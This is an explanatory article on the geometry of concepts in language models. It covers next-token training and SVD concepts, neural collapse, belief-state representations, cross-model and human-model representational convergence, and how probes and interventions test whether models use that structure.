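Language models can resolve such ambiguities from context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper place from layer to layer. A theory based on word pairs can explain where the circle comes from, but not how the model identifies this "May" as a month. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) begins to address this by applying a similar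 analysis to models that predict the next token from a whole context.

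## How does next-token training form concepts that nobody labelled?

Word2vec learns from pairs of neighbouring words, but a language model predicts each word from everything before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) therefore uses a table, called the support matrix, with a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Unlike a table of word pairs, the support matrix preserves word order, because "a bird is a kind of" and "an animal is a kind of" have separate columns.

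The table ignores how often a word follows a context, but this matters little after long training. Training can always improve a prediction slightly by lowering the score of a word that never occurs in that context, so the gap between the scores of possible and impossible words keeps growing. The differences among the scores of possible words, which reflect their frequencies, stay finite. Eventually the gap almost entirely determines the directions of the vectors.

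### Plants and animals from ones and zeros

Suppose a small training text contains sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is", with "apple" and "tulip" after the two contexts about plants and "dog" and "shark" after the two about animals. Each context allows two of the four words, so each column averages one half. Subtracting this average centres the table:

| Word | grows roots | has green leaves | has teeth | has a brain |
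|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| tulip | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| shark | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A method called singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns. It plays the same role as the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix, but it gives separate numbers to words and contexts. Each pattern k has a number u_k for every word, a number v_k for every context, and a singular value σ_k that measures its importance. The patterns add up to the table:

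entry(word, context) = Σ σ_k u_k(word) v_k(context)

A single pattern, with a singular value of 2, reproduces this table. It gives 0.5 to the plants and their contexts, and −0.5 to the animals and theirs. The entry for "apple" after "grows roots" is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the entry for "dog" in the same context is 2 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5. Nobody labelled anything as a plant or an animal, but the only pattern in the table is the contrast between them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each such pattern a concept. In their theory, the model never builds the table, but training leads its word and context vectors to these patterns.

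Now add the context "has fur", which only "dog" follows, and "has gills", which only "shark" follows. The table then has two patterns:

| Word | Pattern with singular value 2.12 | Pattern with singular value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.5 | 0 |
| tulip | 0.5 | 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| shark | −0.5 | −0.71 |

The words with a negative number in the first column are the animals, and those that also have a positive number in the second column are the furry animals. With p patterns there are up to 2^p combinations of signs, and using more patterns gives finer categories. A word counts as more typical of its category if its numbers are further from zero, so membership is a matter of degree.

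Zhao and Thrampoulidis built such tables from children's stories and from Wikipedia, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Single patterns mostly made no sense to a human reader, but combinations of the top five to seven identified groups such as months, numbers, proper names and past-tense verbs. In the stories, the signs of the first two patterns identified verbs, and the third separated past from present tense. For GPT-2, the full table would have taken too much computation to analyse, so they applied the method to the model's own vectors and found groups based more on meaning. Only some combinations gave a coherent group, and they judged this by looking at the most typical words, which is weaker evidence than a test on held-out words.

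The theory also predicts the order of learning. If the vectors start very small, each pattern stays near zero, then rises sharply at a time proportional to 1/σ. In the example, the contrast between plants and animals would appear in slightly less than half the time the contrast between dog and shark takes. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences like these behaved similarly. It had learned "animals" and "plants" after 20 passes through the data, but categories such as "lives in water" took 40 to 200.

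These results depend on strong simplifying assumptions. The vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are words, far more than language models usually have. Training has to continue almost indefinitely, and the proof about the order of learning replaces the usual loss with squared error. The theory also lets every context's vector take any value, although a real network has to compute it from the words in the context.

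### Contexts that never repeat

If context vectors can take any value, two contexts develop similar vectors only by sharing next words. "San Francisco is famous for its" occurs often enough to precede several words, but a passage of a thousand words almost never occurs twice, so it almost always has exactly one next word in the training text. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that most of a language model's training consists of contexts with only one next word.

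Theory predicts that similarity of meaning should disappear from a classifier's last layer when researchers train it until its errors vanish, with one correct label per example and equally common labels. The vectors in that layer tend towards an arrangement called neural collapse, in which all examples with the same label end up at the same point and the points for different labels are equally far apart. In a collapsed image classifier, cars are as far from trucks as they are from dogs.

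The plant and animal table shows why. If each of the four words follows a single context that no other word shares, the centred table has three patterns with equal singular values, so no contrast is more important than any other. Every pair of words has a cosine of −1/3, like the corners of a tetrahedron seen from its centre, and "apple" is as far from "tulip" as from "shark". Yet language models clearly learn that "Mary broke the" should be followed by something rigid and inanimate.

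To see what happens during training, Zhao and colleagues invented three small languages in which every context has one correct next word, but contexts still share hidden attributes.

In the simplest setup, an input consists of an identification number, a variety of colour and a variety of shape, such as "768", "dark red" and "small circle". The correct output is the single token for "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible outputs, and each of the 800 examples has its own number. In the training labels, "red circle" is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

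Another language has sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. The categories of the subject and verb together restrict the object, much as a cat devours tuna rather than cookies. Some categories are far more common than others, as in real text. The third language has nested brackets, and the category of the last word depends on an earlier word selected by its position in the sentence's tree, not by its distance from the last word.

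Zhao and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes on each language and recorded the last-layer vector for every example. They took the inner product of every pair of vectors and compared the results with two predictions. The semantic prediction is the number of attributes the two examples share. In the colour language, this is 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue star. The collapse prediction is 1 if the two examples have the same output and 0 otherwise.

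In all three languages, the vectors matched the semantic prediction best early in training. In the colour language, the correlation came close to 1 for some models, then declined as the vectors moved towards collapse. The correlation rose higher and then fell further in larger models, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early structure. The early match remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same output, so clustering of identical outputs can't fully explain it either.

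The late stage was less uniform. In the sentence language, the similarities faded without forming a clean collapsed pattern. In the bracket language, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept much of their semantic structure to the end of training. Semantic structure could also remain visible in earlier layers after the last layer had moved towards collapse.

The same rise and fall appeared in a much simpler model, which adds one vector per input token and scales the sum to length one. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting values, the first training step pushes this model towards the semantic arrangement, while the lowest possible loss requires collapse. The colour language suggests why. About 133 examples contain "dark red", and they all push its vector towards the outputs for red things. The examples with "light red" push its vector the same way, so the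 two vectors become similar. Each identification number occurs in only one example, so its vector changes slowly at first. Later, the model can still reduce its loss by pushing the eight outputs further apart, which removes what red circles and red squares have in common.

Part of the explanation is that contexts followed by different words can still contain some of the same words. A network that computes its vectors from the words in a context will give such contexts similar vectors unless training separates them.

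### Do language models ever collapse?

Large language models probably don't reach the collapsed pattern. The toy models made up to 10,000 passes through the same few hundred or few thousand examples, whereas developers usually train language models on mostly fresh text. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to that setting. The pattern also needs K − 1 dimensions for K outputs, and Gemma 2B has less than a hundredth of the dimensions its vocabulary would require.

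Gemma-2B's vectors also suggest that a language model's training may end at a stage that models trained on the toy languages only pass through. In a collapsed model, the vectors for bird tokens would be as far from those for mammal tokens as from any others, but Gemma-2B gives sibling categories clearly similar vectors.

Short contexts, such as the first few words of a document, recur with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues don't know whether these cases help establish semantic structure or are too rare to matter.

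Fresh text also requires the model to learn which words could come next, because memorizing which word followed each old context doesn't help with a new one. Two passages may make the same next words likely even if the same word never followed both in the training text.

### Belief states

Computational mechanics is a theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. It treats text as the output of a process that is always in one of several states. The predictor can't observe the state, so it needs a probability for each one, and this set of probabilities is its belief state. Contexts that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so the predictor can treat them as one kind.

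*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn such beliefs. One of the processes it used has three hidden states. At each step, the process has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits a letter. State 1 emits A 85 per cent of the time and B and C 7.5 per cent of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same proportions.

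Before any letter arrives, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The table shows how Bayes' rule updates this belief if the next letter is B.

| State | Belief after A | After a possible move | Chance of emitting B | Product of the last two | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
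| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

Dividing each product by the total of all three gives the new belief. In general, if η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix with the probabilities of emitting letter x while moving from each state to each other state, then

new belief = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points produced by different sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

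Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, giving it no information about the states. They fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped vectors closely reproduced the fractal, including on data not used to fit the map. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

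In this process, though, the belief and the probabilities of the next letter determine each other, so the model could have represented only the probabilities. A second process, which separates the two, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. Several of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs much better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). A distinction that doesn't matter for the next bit may matter for a later one, so a model that discarded it would eventually predict badly. But the match appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all layers, which also gives the linear map more inputs.

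### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this difference on three-state processes of the same family. Attention starts from the belief before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token. The corrections shrink with distance because older tokens carry less information about the current state. If x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, the correction from a token n positions back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

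With the numbers above, x is 0.05, so each step back multiplies the correction by 0.85. For the sequence A, B, adding the corrections gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, whereas the correct probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The negative value shows that the sums can't be probabilities. In the trained models, the rest of the layer transformed this first approximation into nearly the correct shape. The formula for the first approximation fitted best when the letters were only moderately informative.

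The theory also predicted that a single attention head couldn't produce the required corrections when x is above one third. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did perform worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

### Several hidden variables at once

Text depends on many things at once, such as topic, language and mood. If five hidden variables have three states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a joint belief about them takes 242 dimensions. A separate belief about each variable takes two dimensions, or ten in total.

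In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five such processes. Each combination of outputs had its own token, so the tokens did not show that there were five parts. After training, 95 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors still lay in 11 dimensions, and each variable had its own plane, nearly orthogonal to the others. This also happened in models with 480 dimensions, which had more than enough room to represent the joint belief.

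The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one. The models still used about ten dimensions at first, and with enough noise they later used more. Transformers therefore seem biased towards representing parts separately, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. This may be another reason why unrelated concepts, such as language and gender, have nearly orthogonal directions in larger models.

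### A ring hidden in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid an artificial variable in text that is closer to English than letters from an artificial process are. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

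A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The probe explained about half the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). On the same documents, R² was 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the R² therefore comes from recognising the directions rather than from learning the ring.

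The ring showed up more clearly in the arrangement of the eight states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the model's vectors for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a ring on their own. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted a circle best. In the control model, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. The circle was real but not the main structure, accounting for 38 per cent of the variation among the averages.

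Jerpelea changed the statistics of the training text, and the geometry changed with them. This partly provides the experiment that research on word co-occurrence lacks. The result suggests that months could form a circle partly because texts move from one month to the next. But it is a single small study with one ring, and it didn't test whether the model uses the circle.

### Belief states in larger models

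In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. They did not train the models further, so each model had to work out the process from the prompt. In the best layer, linear probes explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs.

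These scores make the models look somewhat better than they are, because probes also did surprisingly well on control strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Probes still scored higher on the real strings in most cases, by amounts that followed the theory's predictions. When the researchers replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match it, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, every belief includes a prediction for the next letter, and that prediction alone might explain the shift.

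A belief that can be decoded from a model doesn't always explain the model's behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could recover the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian assistant from models fine-tuned to imitate it. But errors in the decoded beliefs did not predict errors in the models' choices.

A model's vectors can lie along curves that represent its beliefs about continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and found that its vectors lay along one curve as the average of the numbers varied and along another as their spread varied. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value. The predictions also became more spread out, as if the model had become less certain, and their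 spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

Ordinary prose is harder to study because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model read stories and rate, after every sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's vectors for the story alone, before any question mentioned an emotion. The distances between six emotions in the vectors also closely matched the distances in the ratings (r = 0.92). This suggests that the model represents a story's mood without being asked about it. But the probes predicted the model's own ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the model updates its beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

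## Do different models, and people, organise concepts alike?

A network trained only to predict text can form categories that nobody gave it, and another network might form different ones. If systems that learn about the same world tend to form the same categories, researchers can start from human concepts, as the WordNet experiments do, and expect to find them inside a model. Otherwise, a model may rely on categories that have no human name.

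### Two hypotheses of convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different models and people will organise concepts similarly. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

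Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved that a certain condition guarantees such agreement. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two distant parts of a gas at thermal equilibrium, but explain them with different hidden variables, one of which is temperature. Either part alone reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties natural. Whatever variable the other observer uses to explain the link between the two parts must then determine the temperature, because that variable has to account for everything the parts have in common. The proof assumes that the observers already agree in their predictions, and some systems have no natural variable, so it can't establish that "bird" or "justice" is one.

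One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that people already differ in their abstractions although their brains are nearly identical. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no concept of zero. Another commenter finds the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, which depends on human instincts and history. Someone concedes in reply that islanders near the equator may never use the concept of snow, but argues that people who do have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it.

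*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Text and images are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general models to have more similar representations, because few representations serve many tasks well, large networks are better at finding them, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also acknowledge limits, such as the difficulty of conveying "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture.

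### Comparing spaces that share no axes

Researchers compare two models by looking at the similarities among the vectors within each one. They can't compare the vectors entry by entry, because each model has its own axes and often its own number of dimensions. In this invented example, the second model's space is the first one rotated by 90 degrees.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| canary | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
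| trout | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| piano | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The inner products are the same in both models, even though the vectors look unrelated. Canary and trout have an inner product of 3, and each has an inner product of −2 with piano. A table of all such inner products therefore describes how the concepts are arranged without depending on the axes.

One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is in effect the cosine between two such tables after centring. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average overlap between each item's k closest items in one model and its k closest in the other, as a share of k.

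Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours to compare language models with image models. They gave the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. The best score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the agreement is weak, or strong but obscured by noise.

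### How much similarity is chance?

Any such score needs a baseline, because unrelated models don't always score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider models get higher CKA scores by chance. For two sets of independent random vectors, each with n items and d dimensions, the expected score is about d/(n + d). The table gives this value for n = 1,024, the number of items in the paper's comparison.

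| Dimensions in each model | Expected CKA for unrelated random vectors |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |

Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so their baseline differs from these figures. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score with k neighbours and n items is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of dimensions. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is far above chance, though far below the maximum of 1.

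Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If the original analysis picked the best pair of layers, they do the same after every shuffle. They then find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

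calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match image models better in which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they match better in distances or overall layout. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. If it holds for concepts, a language model and an image model might both place canaries near sparrows but differ in how far apart they place birds and fish.

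Models could also agree without having found the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but doubts that the models and their capacity alone can explain it, because a representation also depends on the data. Language models learn from overlapping text, so shared word statistics could make them similar. Even captions and photographs reflect what people choose to write about and photograph.

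### Context moves each concept differently

All these comparisons use one fixed vector for each item, but a word's vector in a hidden layer depends on the words before it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how that vector changes. They used 23 base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The models came from six families, including Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2, and had about 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

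Hu and colleagues put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt of the form "Thinking of the following concept: canary." They also put each word into five other prompts, which mention its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. If r(w, τ) is the vector of word w in prompt τ, and τ₀ is the neutral prompt, the word's displacement is

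φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give detailed results, context shifted different concepts in different directions for a given prompt. The first principal component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in the displacements' directions. If context added the same vector to every concept, all displacements for a given prompt would be equal.

But that figure leaves out the average displacement, because principal components describe variation around the average. Hu and colleagues' measure of spread implies that a typical displacement was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. Each prompt therefore moves all words partly in the same direction and partly in a way specific to each word.

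These individual movements depend partly on meaning. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many similar words in word2vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32.

### Predicting one model's movements from another's

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of movements in one model could predict the movements in another. Suppose that "canary" moves much as "sparrow" does in Qwen2.5-7B, and that we want to predict how "canary" moves in Llama 3.1 8B. We can use the movement of "sparrow" in Llama as a guide. The full method does this with 80 per cent of the words at once and tests the predictions on the rest:

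predicted φ_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, j) φ_B(j) / Σ |s_A(w, j)|

Here A is the source model, B is the target model, and j runs over the words used for prediction. The weight s_A(w, j) is the cosine between the displacements of w and j in model A.

The method predicted displacements in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B much better than shuffled weights or random vectors did. It partly predicted which words would move furthest and the directions words moved in after the average movement was subtracted. This is good evidence that the models share more than a common reaction to the prompt.

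To see which models agree most, Hu and colleagues compared the displacements in each model with those in Qwen2.5-32B, which scored highest on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used CKA and the Grassmann margin, which measures how closely the main patterns of displacement coincide.

| Measure of agreement with Qwen2.5-32B | Correlation with MMLU score | Correlation with model size |
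|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Grassmann margin | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Agreement with the reference model correlated more strongly with ability, measured by MMLU score (0.78), than with size (0.31), and the correlation with size was not statistically significant. Both correlations cover only 16 models, because the six Pythia models had no MMLU scores. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are therefore wide, running from about 0.46 to 0.92 for ability and from about −0.21 to 0.70 for size. Five of the 16 models also belong to the same family as the reference model. Hu and colleagues add that better models may simply have had better training data.

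The arrangement of the concepts was also similar across models. For about 300 words in the same prompt, CKA (corrected for the number of dimensions) between layers at the same relative depth stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with image models. Agreement was much lower when Hu and colleagues scrambled the contexts, or compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector. Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics can't account for the agreement, but that is too strong, because word2vec and GloVe capture only which pairs of words occur together, while large language models could share richer statistics of whole passages.

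### What is left of the fixed vector?

Park et al. derive their vectors for "bird" and "animal" from unembedding vectors, which by design don't vary with context. In the middle layers, a concept is better described as a cloud of vectors, one for each context. The average of these vectors can still be useful. A single steering vector can reproduce the shift that a context applies to all words, but not the part of the shift that differs from word to word.

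The relations between concepts are more stable across contexts than the vectors themselves. This may help explain a long-standing puzzle in psychology, how a concept can be flexible yet remain the same concept. Hu and colleagues also collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words and found that the similarities among a word's vectors in different passages matched well across models. But they measured the relations between different concepts only in their six prompts, and only in English, so it is unclear how far those relations hold in ordinary text. Because context changes the vectors, a comparison with people also depends on the context a researcher uses to obtain them.

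### Categories and their typical members

People don't treat all members of a category as equally good examples. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical items were of their category, and they rated oranges as more typical fruit than squash. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines two of Rosch's datasets with a similar one from 1978, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. It compares this human data with the vectors of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

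They first sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, without telling the algorithm what the categories were. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, which are the same in every context, and about 0.55 across the models' best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The models' categories therefore resembled the human ones but differed in many ways.

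Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". For input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 in BERT and below 0.15 in most models that generate text. The correlations were even lower in the layers that gave the best clusters, where the vectors came from the prompt "This is a robin", with the other words substituted for "robin" in turn.

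Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance)

Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. However, the clustering algorithm, k-means, groups the model's own vectors so that squared distances within each group are small, while people never saw those vectors. The method therefore almost guarantees this result, which provides little evidence about whether human minds are less efficient.

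### Concepts from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match with people. They showed LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the word, "moon". They used the vector from which the model predicts the answer as its representation of the concept. Because the description specifies which meaning is intended, this method avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

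The model gave the exact expected word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. The relations among its concepts also became more stable. Its similarity table after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with its table after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24. Xu and colleagues also tested 66 other models, and those with tables closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83).

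They then compared LLaMA3-70B with people and with FastText, which gives each word a single vector.

| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Assigning objects to human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out correctly a third of the time, and disagreement among people limits accuracy to 67.7 per cent. The model did worst where people relied on colour or texture, which text may describe poorly. The descriptions may have helped it somewhat with categories, since a definition often includes the object's category.

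Xu and colleagues also tested finer distinctions, such as how fast or how large different animals are, using people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property. Predictions from the model's vectors correlated with the ratings at more than 0.5 in 48 of the 52 combinations, with a median of 0.82.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies find that models share people's broad categories, but their other results come from different tests on different vectors. Shani and colleagues used single words with little or no context, while Xu and colleagues used full descriptions along with examples of the task. Context changes a concept's vector a lot, so the two methods could produce quite different results for the same model.

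The two studies also compared the vectors with human judgements in different ways. Shani and colleagues' test assumes that the vector for a typical bird lies close to the vector for "bird". But "bird" is more general and more common than "robin", and its vector may reflect those differences as well as what birds are like. Xu and colleagues' ratings concern one property at a time, such as speed, and their method estimates each one separately. A model could therefore represent the size, speed and habitat of every bird quite accurately even if cosine similarity to "bird" were a poor guide to typicality.

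The studies are therefore compatible, since a language model can contain much of the information behind people's finer judgements without arranging its word vectors by typicality. Xu and colleagues didn't test typicality itself, so applying their method to Rosch's items would be the most direct way to find out whether the weak correlations come from the models or the measurement. They also caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

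## Does the model use the structure that researchers find?

Xu and colleagues' caution applies to most of the structure researchers have found in language models. A concept may be readable from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it to generate text. In Qwen3 14B, for example, linear prototypes usually placed organisms in the right parent category, but steering the model with them mostly failed.

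A successful probe can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned to do the task on its own, using the vectors only to recognise individual words. Or the information may be in the vectors without affecting anything the model does later.

### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for the first problem. If a probe's task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the researcher creates a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label wherever the word occurs.

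| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| canary | noun | verb |
| sings | verb | adverb |
| loudly | adverb | verb |

The language model can't have learned these control labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can predict them correctly only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control labels. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

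| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did best on the real task, but only by 0.1 points, and it memorised random labels almost as well. Its high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

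*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on a control task is always due to the probe. Its own probe scored 74.48 per cent on one, although other tests had suggested that this probe was the most selective.

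For a category such as "bird", the tests on held-out words serve much the same purpose.

### Changing the internal state

The second problem is that a model may contain information it doesn't use. Selectivity can't detect this, so researchers have to change the model's internal state and see what happens to the output. They can steer the model, remove information from its state (ablation), or replace part of the state with the corresponding part from another text (swapping).

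The toy model with three tokens shows the difference. Its context vector is (2, 1), and the second entry separates "bird" from "fish". For the swap, suppose a text about trout gives the vector (1.5, −0.5).

| Change | New context vector | bird | fish | piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Steering: add (0, −2) | (2, −1) | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.6% |
| Ablation: set the second entry to 0 | (2, 0) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
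| Ablation: set both entries to 0 | (0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Swap: take the second entry from the trout text | (2, −0.5) | 26.7% | 72.5% | 0.8% |

Steering is usually the weakest of these tests because it shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. In the last layer, adding (0, −2) to the context vector favours "fish" by simple arithmetic, even if no text ever moves the vector that way. A large push can also put the model in a state that no text produces, as may have happened with "Long live the women".

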